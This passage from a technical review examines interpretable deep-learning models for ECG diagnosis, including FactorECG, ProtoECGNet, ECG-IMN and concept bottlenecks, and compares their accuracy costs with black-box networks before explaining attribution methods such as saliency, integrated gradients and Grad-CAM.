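After training, 11 of the 32 factors carried no significant information, which left 21. This number depends on the model's information budget and the data, so it is not a count of the separate processes in the heart. Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained similar autoencoders with different information budgets and got 18 informative factors with the smallest budget and 51 with the largest. Adding a second collection of ECGs raised the number to 80.

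To find out what a factor means, van de Leur and colleagues set all factors to zero, which makes the decoder draw the average beat of the training data. They then move one factor from −5 to 5, leave the rest at zero, and plot the redrawn beats on top of one another. Moving factor 8 changes the distance between the P wave and the QRS complex, so they take it to encode the PR interval. Factors 6, 23 and 27 change the size of the P wave and matter for diagnoses such as atrial fibrillation. Factor 10 follows the heart rate. A single beat can reflect the rate because a fast rate shortens the QT interval and brings the previous beat's T wave into view, and both changes show in the redrawn traces.

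These meanings are approximate. Factor 10 has a correlation of 0.96 with the measured heart rate, but factor 8 has a correlation of only 0.62 with the PR interval, so a linear relationship with factor 8 explains about 38% of the variation in PR intervals. For factor 25 and QRS duration, the figure is about 22%. The redrawn beats show how a factor changes an average heartbeat. Because the decoder is not linear, the same factor may have a different effect in a patient whose other factors are far from zero. Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, a rare abnormality with a short PR interval, corresponds to a combination of factors 8 and 12. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, had earlier reduced a heartbeat to 25 features and claimed only that these could be interpreted "in many cases".

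In the second stage, van de Leur and colleagues used the factors to fit a logistic regression for each of 35 standard ECG diagnoses. Each regression is a formula like the invented one for weakly pumping hearts. Suppose the formula for first-degree AV block gives factor 8 a weight of 0.9. A value of 2 on that factor then adds 1.8 to the patient's log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the diagnosis by about six. The doctor can see from the redrawn beats that high values of factor 8 mean a longer PR interval, and then check the interval on the patient's own trace.

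To get the best possible performance in detecting a weak heart and predicting death within a year, the team used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Nobody can read such a sum directly, so they applied SHAP, an attribution method, to score each factor's importance. This is a post-hoc explanation of a black box that takes factors as inputs. FactorECG is therefore not interpretable from end to end in the two tasks where a doctor cannot check the answer against the trace. *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods* (Van de Leur, Hassink and van Es, 2022) nevertheless counts XGBoost with SHAP among its interpretable models.

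That letter answers critics who asked why a model should use learned factors that mostly mirror known measurements. The Utrecht team replied that the known measurements alone do not predict as well. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for its analysis of ECGs from 41,927 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, saying that single parameters such as the PR interval omit subtle but relevant information. The Utrecht team's letter also defends the split into two stages. Because the encoder is fixed before anyone chooses a diagnosis, the same ECG always gets the same factors, and a small hospital dataset is enough to fit the second stage.

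The factors showed that the model counts ST elevation as evidence of a weak heart, which suggests that it was partly detecting patients in the middle of a heart attack. Such patients are common in a large hospital but rare in a screening programme, so van de Leur and colleagues warn that the model may do worse in the general population.

The factors do not capture everything in the ECG. Beats redrawn from them had an average correlation of 0.90 with the originals, but only 0.62 to 0.70 for ST elevation that suggested a heart attack and for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. The training data included few ECGs of these kinds. For these patients, a doctor who relies on the factors is reading about a beat that differs noticeably from the real one. The decoder also sometimes gets the height of the R wave wrong, and extra and dropped beats are already lost when the ECG is reduced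 to a median beat.

Two later systems try to give the factors a clearer meaning. Patlatzoglou and colleagues linked a second autoencoder, called SCAN, to the factors of the first. It works in both directions, so a user can enter an age and see the typical heartbeat for it. In these heartbeats, the PR interval lengthens and the QRS complex gets smaller as age rises. *I-GraphECG* argues that the factors in FactorECG have no fixed physical meaning, and replaces them with quantities that have units and limits, such as conduction delays. A fixed physical model then redraws the heartbeat from these quantities. A trained network still estimates them from the ECG, but a delay in milliseconds can be checked for plausibility, unlike a factor value of 2.

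### ProtoECGNet: diagnosis by resemblance

Doctors often recognise an ECG because it looks like one they have seen before. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a network that has to diagnose by resemblance. They trained it on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs with 71 possible labels. Two physicians grouped the labels by the kind of visual inspection each one requires, and the network has a separate branch for each group.

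| Branch | Labels | What a prototype covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | The whole ten seconds |
| Shape | 52 | About 0.94 seconds, in all leads |
| Whole-trace patterns, such as electrolyte disturbances | 3 | The whole ten seconds, in all leads |

Take the shape branch. A convolutional network turns the 1,000 time steps of the recording into 32 positions, each described by 512 numbers. A prototype is a block of the same kind of numbers, three positions long, that belongs to one diagnosis. The network slides the prototype along the recording and at each place computes

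similarity = a × (z · p) / (|z| |p|)

where z is the stretch of the new ECG, p is the prototype and a is a scaling constant. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and it is largest when they point in the same direction. The network averages the five highest similarities to get one score per prototype. In the other two branches the prototype covers the full recording, so one comparison is enough. A final classifier, the fusion classifier, combines the evidence from all three branches into a score for each of the 71 labels. Its training penalises unnecessary weights, which silences prototypes that contribute little.

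Besides penalising wrong diagnoses, training shapes the prototypes with four further terms:

- Clustering rewards an ECG for resembling at least one prototype of a diagnosis it has.
- Separation penalises resemblance to prototypes of diagnoses it lacks.
- Diversity discourages prototypes from duplicating one another.
- A contrastive term draws prototypes together if their diagnoses often occur in the same patient and pushes them apart if they seldom do.

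Up to this point, a prototype is only a list of numbers. In a step called projection, Sethi and colleagues tie each prototype to a segment of a real training ECG, which the doctor can look at. They alternate training and projection until performance on separate validation data stops improving.

In one example from Sethi and colleagues, the network diagnoses a heart attack affecting the front wall of the heart and the wall between the ventricles. The doctor sees the new ECG with the stretch from 5 to 5.9 seconds highlighted, next to a training ECG with its own highlighted stretch and a similarity of 9.09. Sethi and colleagues write that the model "appears to have identified a match" based on raised ST segments in leads such as V2 to V4. Like the doctor, they had to infer the reason by looking at the two traces, because the network computed the similarity from internal numbers that might reflect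 the ST segments, the height of the QRS complexes or the noise in the recording.

Sethi and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design, and they are right in one respect, because the score is part of the calculation. Changing the score would change the result, whereas software can draw a heat map without affecting the diagnosis. But they also criticize heat maps for showing where a model looked without explaining why it made the diagnosis, and that criticism applies to a pair of highlighted ECGs as well. The contrastive term makes the problem slightly worse by teaching the network to treat two prototypes as alike partly because their diagnoses occur together in patients, even if the traces do not look alike.

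The highlighted window is also narrower than the stretch of recording the network used. In the ResNet18 design that the shape branch is based on, each of the 32 positions can draw on 435 neighbouring time steps, or more than four seconds at 100 samples a second. The middle of that stretch usually has the most influence, but a feature outside the highlighted 0.94 seconds, such as an early beat two seconds before, could affect the score without appearing in the explanation.

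A doctor who sees a prototype for first-degree AV block gets a real ECG with a long PR interval and can measure the interval on both that trace and the patient's. This is a good way to check the diagnosis, but it doesn't establish that the network relied on the PR interval.

### ECG-IMN: a new formula for every patient

A linear formula is easy to read but treats every patient alike. Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-IMN*, keep the formula and let a deep network choose fresh weights for each ECG. The network takes in all 12 leads, compresses them with three blocks of filters, and expands the result until it has one weight for every voltage in the recording. At 500 samples a second that is 60,000 weights. It also produces an offset, b. The result is then

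z = Σ W(lead, t) × X(lead, t) + b

where X is the standardised voltage, and a standard function turns z into a probability. Thambawita and colleagues trained versions that separate normal ECGs from each of four groups of abnormalities, among them heart attacks and conduction disturbances. The training loss is

classification error + λ × average size of the weights

with λ set to 0.0001, which favours maps in which few weights matter.

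The clinician sees a map of the products W × X. A positive product pushes the result towards a diagnosis such as a heart attack, and a negative one pushes it towards normal. Single voltages are too fine to read, so the software adds up the products in windows of about half a second. Within a window, weights that keep changing sign cancel out, while a sustained pattern such as a raised ST segment leaves a large total. The choice of window affects the map, and Thambawita and colleagues plan to adapt it to the patient's heart rate. They have not yet measured how well the maps agree with regions that experts have marked.

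They describe the model as strictly linear and its maps as faithful by design. The products and the offset do add up exactly to z, but the weights depend on the ECG, so the model as a whole is not linear. For example, if the network always sets the weight equal to a single input voltage, a voltage of 3 gets a weight of 3, and the result is 9. A reader who assumes the weight stays at 3 will expect a voltage of 4 to give 3 × 4 = 12, but the network changes the weight to 4, and the result is 16. The map correctly divides up the result for this ECG, but a doctor cannot use it to work out what would happen if the ST segment were a little lower.

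An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the map shows the important evidence. The offset b comes from the same deep network, which has processed the whole recording. The network could in principle set every weight close to zero and let b determine the output, and the equation would still hold. The training loss slightly favors this, because it penalizes large weights but not a large offset. A developer could check for this by reporting how much of z comes from b.

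The map is especially poor at showing signs that consist of something missing. Standardising gives each lead an average of zero, so a flat stretch of trace usually lies near zero and adds almost nothing to the sum, whatever its weight. If a version of ECG-IMN were trained to detect atrial fibrillation, its map could hardly highlight the place where the P wave should be, even if the network had used the wave's absence to set all the other weights.

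The explanation ECG-IMN offers is closest to an attribution method built into the model. It is better than a separate heat map in that the final sum needs no approximation. But the reasons for the 60,000 weights are as hidden as in any other deep network.

### Concept bottlenecks: findings first, diagnosis second

A concept bottleneck model has to name its findings before it may diagnose. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the general form as

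ŷ = f(g(x))

where g is a network that turns the input x into probabilities for a list of named findings, and f makes the diagnosis ŷ from those probabilities alone. Developers usually keep f simple, for example a weighted sum.

An invented bottleneck for left bundle branch block could use the three signs in the written rule. Suppose that g gives 0.95 for a wide QRS complex, 0.90 for broad R waves and 0.20 for the absence of Q waves, and that f is

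log-odds = −6 + 3 × (sum of the three)

The log-odds are 0.15, which is a probability of 0.54. A cardiologist who finds no Q waves in V5 and V6 can change the 0.20 to 1, which raises the probability to 0.93. None of the other deep designs lets doctors make corrections in terms they already use.

Labelling the findings as well as the diagnoses in the training data is expensive. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) also note in *TRACE* that the concepts a bottleneck learns need not be the intended ones. If developers train g and f together, the network can encode other information in the exact value of a finding's probability. For example, it might learn to output 0.90 for broad R waves in younger patients and 0.95 in older ones, and f could then use age even though nobody listed it as a finding. Rounding every finding to yes or no would prevent most of this, but it would also discard legitimate information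 about uncertainty.

Researchers have built several ECG models similar to the bottleneck. ZETA, the system in *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (2025), avoids the labelling. A language model lists the observations a cardiologist would make for and against each diagnosis, and the developers check and tidy the lists. A second model, already trained on ECGs and text, scores how well the recording fits each observation. The clinician can read each observation and its score, but the score measures how similar the network's representations of the recording and the text are, which is a looser measure than the probability that the observation is true.

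TRACE, built by Jia, Ma and colleagues, is organized around broad aspects of the heart rather than single findings. It compresses the ECG into 32 numbers and reserves 16 for blood supply, 8 for the heart's structure and 8 for conduction. Each diagnosis may use only its own group, so of the 32 numbers, only the 8 for conduction affect the result for a conduction disturbance. A clinician can see which group produced a diagnosis, but the individual numbers within a group have no names.

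The group names may not match what the groups represent, because all 32 numbers come from one shared summary of the ECG. Information about structure can enter the conduction group, and training discourages such overlap without ruling it out. When Jia, Ma and colleagues assigned diagnoses to groups arbitrarily as a control, AUROC stayed within 0.34 percentage points of the medically sensible version, and a second measure of accuracy showed no significant difference. They conclude that the medical grouping makes the model auditable without reducing accuracy on the second measure. The same result means that good performance is no evidence that the "conduction" group represents conduction. The designers chose that name, and only separate tests of the group's content can support it.

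*CADENCE* (2026) looks for named concepts in a foundation model that other researchers trained. It represents each concept by the model's average pattern of internal activity over the ECGs that show it. The patterns for atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, a related rhythm, are similar, with a cosine of 0.81, and those for diagnoses with a wide QRS complex also group together. This suggests that the model has learned some real cardiology. However, the model doesn't have to base its diagnoses on these concepts, so CADENCE is a post-hoc explanation and not a bottleneck.

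### How much a hidden encoder matters

FactorECG, ProtoECGNet, ECG-IMN and the concept bottlenecks are only partly interpretable. Their last step is readable, but they all begin with a deep network, the encoder, that nobody can read. A weight of 0.9 on factor 8 is clear, but it is of little use to a doctor if the encoder has given the patient the wrong value for that factor.

A hidden step does little harm if someone can check its result another way. A doctor can confirm a PR interval of 230 ms with a ruler, whether a written routine or a deep network measured it. The same is true of a named finding such as "no Q wave in V6", as long as the bottleneck passes on only that finding.

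Latent factors are harder to check, but the doctor can compare the redrawn beat with the original. If the two differ in the part that matters, the factors failed to capture it. The doctor can't check a similarity of 9.09 or one of ECG-IMN's weights this way. A cardiologist can agree that two traces look alike, or that the map highlights a sensible place, and still not know whether the encoder responded to what the cardiologist sees. The similarity-based design and ECG-IMN share this weakness with post-hoc heat maps, and calling them interpretable encourages more confidence than their readable parts justify.

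Whether an encoder learns shortcuts also depends on how it was trained. FactorECG's encoder was trained to reconstruct heartbeats without diagnosis labels, so training did not reward shortcuts to a diagnosis, such as interference typical of intensive care. The second stage can still misuse a factor, as the ST elevation result showed, but the misuse is easier to find there. In ProtoECGNet and ECG-IMN, the labels shape the encoder directly, so training rewards a shortcut that predicts the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand that developers test models described as interpretable by design, as they would any other model, therefore applies most strongly to these two.

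## What interpretability costs in accuracy

Rudin's rule would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so applying it requires a fair comparison, with both kinds of model trained on data from the same patients and tested on the same ECGs. One published comparison of this kind found a large loss of accuracy, and several found almost none. The results differ partly because the "interpretable" models vary in how much of their workings a person can read.

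### A benchmark with ECGs from Boston and Brazil

Patlatzoglou and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used 1,169,387 ECGs from 189,542 patients at a Boston hospital to train and test models that estimate a patient's age, sex and risk of dying within five years. They used 50% of the Boston data for training, 10% for tuning and 40% for testing, with no patient in more than one part. They added 2,202,555 ECGs from primary care in Brazil to train the autoencoder that compresses heartbeats into latent factors. All the accuracy figures come from Boston patients.

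The team began with a deep network of a widely used design, then restricted the input and the model step by step.

| Model | Input | Average age error (years) | Sex (AUROC) | Death within five years (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | Full ten-second trace | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Deep network | Median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Deep network | Median beat redrawn from 80 latent factors | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
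| Small neural network | The 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model | The 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | The 80 factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The linear model is much less accurate than the deep network. The patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 16 years, so always guessing the average age would be wrong by roughly 13 years on average. The deep network reduces that error by about 5.5 years, and the linear model by only 3. When predicting death within five years, the deep network ranks 13 out of 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, and the linear model 24.

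### Where the accuracy goes

Replacing the full trace with a median beat hardly affects the estimates of age and sex, but it lowers the AUROC for death from 0.87 to 0.84. The median beat leaves out irregular rhythms and extra beats, which can be signs of illness, so it makes sense that the prediction of death loses the most accuracy.

To measure the effect of compression, Patlatzoglou and colleagues reduced each median beat to 80 factors, redrew it from them and trained the same kind of network on the redrawn beats. The age error rose by 0.73 years and both AUROCs fell by 0.03. Yet the redrawn beats differ from the originals by an average of 0.006 millivolts, or 0.06 mm at the usual scale of ECG paper, which a cardiologist would not notice. A tiny or rare detail barely affects the average redrawing error, so the autoencoder can drop it even if it is highly informative about the patient's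 risk.

Accuracy drops most when the model is made linear. The small neural network and the linear model receive the same 80 factors, but the linear model's age error is 1.66 years higher, and its AUROC is 0.07 lower for sex and 0.05 lower for death. Replacing the network with the linear model accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss for age and sex and nearly half of it for death.

A linear model gives each factor one fixed weight, so it cannot represent a factor that indicates danger at both extremes, or one whose meaning depends on another factor. Patlatzoglou and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder did not fully separate the different kinds of change in the ECG, and that the neural network can use the mixture but the linear model cannot. They did not test an additive model, which can treat both extremes of a factor as dangerous. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come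 from requiring the model to be strictly linear, not from requiring it to be interpretable.

Shortening the linear model's formula reduces accuracy only slightly further. With only the 18 factors from the autoencoder with the smallest information budget, a linear model had an age error of 10.85 years and AUROCs of 0.80 for sex and 0.75 for death. Cutting the formula from 80 terms to 18 lowered the AUROC for death by only 0.01. A small budget reduces the neural network's accuracy more, since its age error was 9.71 years with 18 factors and 8.52 with 51.

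### SCAN

A linear model can explain one patient's result, but it does not show what a typical ECG looks like at a given age or level of risk. SCAN, the symbol-concept association network, is meant to do both. It is a second autoencoder, which takes in a label such as age instead of an ECG. Its encoder turns the label into a mean and a spread for each of the 80 factors, and its decoder works back from the factors to the label. Training minimises

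error in the label + β × D(label's factors, standard) + λ × D(ECG's factors, label's factors)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same charge for information that FactorECG uses, and "standard" means a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The last term ties the factor values that SCAN gives to an age to those of real patients of that age. Factors that change with age end up with a narrow spread, and the others return to the standard values.

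The software estimates a patient's age by passing the ECG through the first autoencoder's encoder and then SCAN's decoder. It draws the typical heartbeat for an age by passing the age through SCAN's encoder and then the first autoencoder's decoder. For a high risk of death, it draws beats with broad QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves and no clear P waves, features that cardiologists know are linked to poor outcomes.

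SCAN predicts less well than the linear model even though its decoder is a more powerful neural network. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that it learns what people with the same label have in common and discards individual differences, such as those due to anatomy or electrode position. They class SCAN as a white box, but its decoder has 53,761 parameters, and nobody can follow how it gets from the factors to an age. SCAN loses the additional accuracy because it draws typical heartbeats, so the linear model is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost by making predictions readable.

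### Comparisons that found little loss

The developers of FactorECG, ProtoECGNet and ECG-IMN all report results close to those of a black-box network.

| System | Task | AUROC of the system | AUROC of the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorECG with logistic regression | 35 standard diagnoses | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| FactorECG with XGBoost | Weakly pumping heart | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| FactorECG with XGBoost | Death within a year | 0.76 | 0.75 |
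| ProtoECGNet | 71 ECG labels | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| ECG-IMN | Heart attack against normal | 0.963 | 0.970 |

FactorECG's best results, for weakly pumping hearts and death, came from XGBoost, which is not readable. Its counterpart in the Boston benchmark is the small neural network, which also came fairly close to the deep network. The 35 standard diagnoses are a better test of readability, because van de Leur and colleagues used logistic regression for them, and the loss was 0.02. The black box's AUROC for death was also a modest 0.75, which made it easier to match. The Boston network reached 0.87, although with different patients and a five-year horizon.

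ProtoECGNet's loss of accuracy depends on how scores are averaged over the 71 labels. If every label counts equally, the prototype model scores 0.913 and the black box 0.925. If common labels count for more, the scores are 0.907 and 0.908, with overlapping confidence intervals. Sethi and colleagues call this statistically comparable, and their conference poster says the model "matches the best black box benchmark". Overlapping intervals do not show that the models are equally accurate, especially since both were tested on the same ECGs, which would make a direct comparison more sensitive. The difference between the averages suggests that the prototype model loses accuracy mainly on rare diagnoses, but the evidence is weak because a few labels have only one positive case in the test set.

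Interpretability's effect on accuracy also varies with the kind of diagnosis. For the 16 rhythm labels, the prototype model scored 0.906 and the black box 0.940. For the 52 labels that depend on the shape of the waves, the prototype model scored higher, 0.905 to 0.887, but the two tied when common labels counted for more.

Without the contrastive term in its training, ProtoECGNet's score for all 71 labels falls from 0.913 to 0.886. But the term can also make prototypes alike for reasons a doctor cannot see in the traces, so the gain in accuracy comes with some loss of interpretability. The comparison with the black box does not measure this loss.

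In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much accuracy a model loses by using prototypes. They trained an encoder on unlabelled ECGs, with and without a layer of prototypes, and tested both versions on six collections of ECGs. With 14 prototypes per label, the prototype version did worse on four of the six, usually by a modest amount. On one collection, with 12 labels for structural heart disease, a version with 83 prototypes per label matched the version without them once there were about 8,000 or more training ECGs. But a cardiologist reviewing that whole model would have to look at 996 prototypes instead of 168.

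The same experiments show that the training method can matter more than the choice between a prototype model and a black box. For structural heart disease, the prototype model pretrained on unlabelled ECGs consistently outperformed a black box with a matching encoder trained only on labelled ones.

ECG-IMN, which generates a new linear formula for each ECG, loses the least accuracy. On all four of its tasks, the AUROC of its single-formula version was 0.004 to 0.007 below that of a plain convolutional network at 100 samples a second, and 0.009 to 0.017 below at 500. Thambawita and colleagues used tasks that are easier than hospital work, since each one separates a single group of abnormalities from normal ECGs and leaves out patients who have neither label.

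One would expect this design to lose little accuracy, because a deep network still sets every weight. When the team removed the part of the network that expands its compressed summary into weights, AUROC fell to about 0.51, barely better than guessing. The linear sum at the end restricts the model very little, so ECG-IMN's results are weak evidence of how accurate a formula with the same weights for every patient would be.

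### Blocked coronary arteries

In an occlusion myocardial infarction, a coronary artery is completely blocked and the patient needs immediate treatment, but the ECG often lacks the clear ST elevation that doctors look for. Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction*, used statistics and expert knowledge to choose 73 measured features from 554 candidates. They tried ten kinds of model on these features and chose a random forest. In 3,287 patients from hospitals that had not supplied training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for practising clinicians and 0.75 for a commercial ECG program.

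Members of the same group later built a deep network for this task. *ECG-SMART-NET* (Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the random forest on 10,893 ECGs from 7,297 patients with chest pain. Both models used median beats, so neither had the advantage of seeing the rhythm.

| Model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-SMART-NET | 0.889 ± 0.027 | 0.587 ± 0.087 |
| Random forest on measured features | 0.864 ± 0.026 | 0.514 ± 0.082 |
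| Standard image-recognition network | 0.857 ± 0.033 | 0.537 ± 0.087 |

Average precision summarises what share of a model's alarms are correct as the alarm threshold changes. With about 6.5% of cases positive, guessing would score about 0.065. ECG-SMART-NET did better than the random forest on both AUROC and average precision, but the gap in AUROC is no larger than the variation from one test portion to the next. The network's design also mattered. ECG-SMART-NET detects patterns within each lead before combining the leads, as a cardiologist does. A standard network designed for photographs did slightly worse than the random forest in AUROC.

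Random forests are only partly explainable, although Riek and colleagues describe them as easily explainable because a researcher selects the inputs. A doctor can check a single input, such as the height of the ST segment in lead V1, but not how the forest combines all 73. Al-Zaiti and colleagues had to apply SHAP afterwards to find out which features mattered most. Some features are also unfamiliar, such as a measure of the angle between the heart's activation and recovery. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy a model loses by using measured features instead of the raw trace. A formula short enough to read might lose more accuracy, but this comparison did not include one.

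### Whether the cost depends on the task

Many standard ECG diagnoses are defined by specific measurements, so experts already know the right inputs, and an interpretable model can start from them. First-degree AV block, for example, is defined by a long PR interval. For this diagnosis, a network can improve only on how reliably the interval is measured when the trace is noisy. No list of measurements defines age, sex or five-year survival, and cardiologists don't routinely read them from an ECG.

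The results fit this explanation loosely. FactorECG and ProtoECGNet lost between 0.01 and 0.02 in AUROC on standard diagnoses, while the linear model in Boston lost 0.10 for sex and 0.11 for death. But the models differ as well as the tasks. ProtoECGNet keeps a deep encoder trained on the diagnoses, whereas the Boston linear model uses factors that an autoencoder learned without labels.

Some evidence does not fit this pattern. *NeuroHD-RA* (2025) reports on models that sort ECGs into normal and abnormal, a task that cardiologists do by eye. Logistic regression and other simple classifiers on hand-crafted features had competitive precision but weaker recall, so they missed more abnormal ECGs. Song and colleagues, however, closed the accuracy gap for structural heart disease, which doctors normally diagnose with an ultrasound scan.

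Patlatzoglou and colleagues accept that their three tasks may not represent all heart conditions. A better test would repeat every step from the full trace to the linear model in the same patients, once for first-degree AV block and once for a weakly pumping heart. If the explanation is right, the loss of accuracy should be close to zero for AV block and substantial for the weakly pumping heart.

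The Boston figures also bear on Rudin's argument that noisy problems favour simple models. Five-year survival is a very noisy outcome, yet a small neural network beat a linear model by 0.81 to 0.76 on the same 80 latent factors. This shows that a noisy outcome is not enough to make a simple model competitive. It does not refute Rudin's claim about meaningful measurements, since latent factors are not measurements of that kind.

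### Whether the lost signal is medicine or artefact

A loss of accuracy matters less if the model should not have used the missing signal. Patlatzoglou and colleagues name two kinds of detail that compression removes and a deep network could exploit: pacing spikes, the sharp marks that a pacemaker leaves on the trace, and rapid, low-amplitude activity, which often comes from the patient's muscles and not the heart.

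Pacing spikes and muscle activity can both carry information about the patient. A pacing spike shows that the patient has a pacemaker, which is plausibly related to age and survival. But the doctor already knows about the pacemaker, so a model that relies on the spike adds less than its AUROC suggests. Muscle activity might reflect a tremor or frailty, or only a cold room. A model that depends on muscle activity could fail at a hospital whose machines filter the signal differently.

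The benchmark cannot separate these possibilities, because it tested the predictions only on patients from the hospital that supplied the training labels. If the deep network's lead over the compressed models shrank in a test at other hospitals, part of that lead probably came from local artefacts. If the lead persisted, the compressed models would be missing something useful about patients.

Compression makes predictions more stable. The network trained on original median beats performed 9.15% worse on average when given redrawn beats, although the two versions look almost identical. The network trained on redrawn beats performed about equally well on both. The team used correlation to measure how consistent the predictions were, and reports 0.85 for the first network and 0.98 for the second.

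The ordinary network's sensitivity is a reason for caution, since a change too small for a doctor to see should rarely alter a prognosis. But the test favours the other network, which could not learn from the details that compression removes and would ignore them whether they were muscle noise or an early sign of disease. The test also doesn't show how well either network works with a misplaced electrode or a different ECG machine.

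This stability does not require an interpretable model either. The network trained on redrawn beats is a black box, and it predicted death with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the linear model.

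## How explanations of deep ECG networks are computed

To explain a deep ECG network after training it, developers usually use an attribution method. Grad-CAM is the most popular, followed by saliency maps, as Wagner, Mehari and colleagues report in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2024). Attribution scores mean different things in different methods, so two methods correctly applied to the same network and patient can highlight different ECG waves.

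In the formulas below, xᵢ is the voltage at one point in one lead, and f(x) is the network's score for a diagnosis, usually the log-odds.

### Saliency, SmoothGrad and gradient times input

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when the voltage at point i changes slightly and all the others stay the same. Software computes it for every point in one backward pass through the network, much as training does for the weights. A saliency map shows its size:

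saliency(i) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

If the gradient at the peak of a T wave is 2 per millivolt, raising that point by 0.01 mV raises the score by about 0.02. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the wave, which can differ sharply from how much the wave contributed to the score. For example, a network's score for an enlarged left ventricle might rise with the height of the R wave up to 3 mV and then level off. In a patient with a 4 mV R wave, the gradient at its peak would be zero, even though the tall wave produced the high score. Taking the absolute value of the gradient also removes its sign, so the saliency map cannot show whether a taller wave would make the diagnosis more or less likely.

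Gradients often jump about from one point to the next. SmoothGrad steadies them by adding random noise to the ECG n times and averaging the results:

SmoothGrad(i) = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at x + noise

The developer has to choose how much noise to add. Noise of 0.1 mV is small compared with a QRS complex but about as tall as a P wave, so the average may describe how the network treats ECGs whose P waves are hidden by noise.

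Gradient times input is meant to measure contribution:

score(i) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input scores each point of the trace by multiplying its voltage by the gradient there. For a linear formula, this score is exactly what the point adds to the result. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes with the voltage. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of the last layer and passes the shares backwards until they reach the trace. Wagner and colleagues note that, with the rule and the type of network they use, it is formally equivalent to gradient times input. Multiplying by the voltage favours tall waves, so at the same gradient an R wave of 1.5 mV gets ten times the score of a P wave of 0.15 mV.

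### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients compares the patient's ECG with a reference ECG, the baseline b. The software moves from the baseline to the patient's ECG in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, computed at b + α(x − b)

This handles the 4 mV R wave because the steps include lower heights at which the score was still rising. The scores for all points add up to f(x) − f(b), so the map explains the difference between the outputs for the ECG and the baseline, and that difference depends on the baseline chosen. Wagner and colleagues suggest a flat line, which represents an ECG without electrical activity.

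An invented detector of missing P waves shows how much depends on this choice. Its only input is the height p of the P wave in millivolts, and its score is

f = 1 − 5p

A patient in atrial fibrillation has no P wave, so p is 0 and the score is 1. A patient with a normal P wave of 0.15 mV has a score of 0.25.

| Method | P wave missing (p = 0) | P wave normal (p = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 5 | 5 |
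| Gradient times input | 0 | −0.75 |
| Integrated gradients from a flat baseline | 0 | −0.75 |
| Integrated gradients from a normal beat | 0.75 | 0 |

The first patient scores 1 only because the P wave is missing, but gradient times input gives the missing wave an attribution of zero, because it multiplies −5 by zero. Integrated gradients from a flat baseline also gives zero, because the flat line has no P wave and also scores 1, so there is no difference to explain. With a normal beat as the baseline, integrated gradients gives (0 − 0.15) × (−5) = 0.75, the full rise in score from 0.25 to 1. Saliency highlights the right place but gives both patients a 5, so a doctor could not tell from the map whether the wave's presence or its absence had affected the result.

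A normal beat is therefore the better baseline for this task, but it causes problems when a diagnosis depends on timing. Suppose the P wave starts 160 ms before the QRS complex in the baseline and 240 ms before it in a patient with first-degree AV block. Halfway between the two ECGs, the software produces a beat with two P waves, each at half height, instead of a single P wave with a PR interval of 200 ms. The network has probably never processed such a beat in training, but its response still contributes to the patient's scores.

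### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works from the network's internal activity instead of the voltages. The developer picks a convolutional layer, usually a late one. If Aₖ(t) is the activity of channel k at time t in that layer, then

weight(k) = average over t of ∂f/∂Aₖ(t)

map(t) = max(0, Σ weight(k) × Aₖ(t))

A channel gets a large weight if more activity in it would raise the score, and the map is high where such channels are active. The second formula discards evidence against the diagnosis.

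Unlike gradient times input, Grad-CAM can highlight a missing feature. If a channel responds to a flat stretch before the QRS complex, it will be active where the P wave should be. But a network can also detect atrial fibrillation with a channel that responds to P waves and lowers the score. That channel is inactive in a patient without P waves, so the map shows nothing there.

The main weakness of Grad-CAM is coarse timing, because convolutional networks shorten the time axis in deeper layers. In ProtoECGNet's shape branch, for example, the final positions on that axis are about 0.3 seconds apart. A Grad-CAM map computed there could hardly separate a P wave from the QRS complex that follows it. Software usually stretches the map to the length of the trace and smooths it, which makes it look more precise than it is. In many designs the first layer also mixes the leads, so the map highlights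 moments in time but can't show which leads mattered.

In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) adapted Grad-CAM to networks that measure ECG intervals and to one that predicts a person's sex. They trained the networks on 8,939 people in one Danish study and tested them on 6,667 in another. The map for QRS duration highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would expect, but the map for the PR interval also highlighted the T wave, which is not part of that interval.

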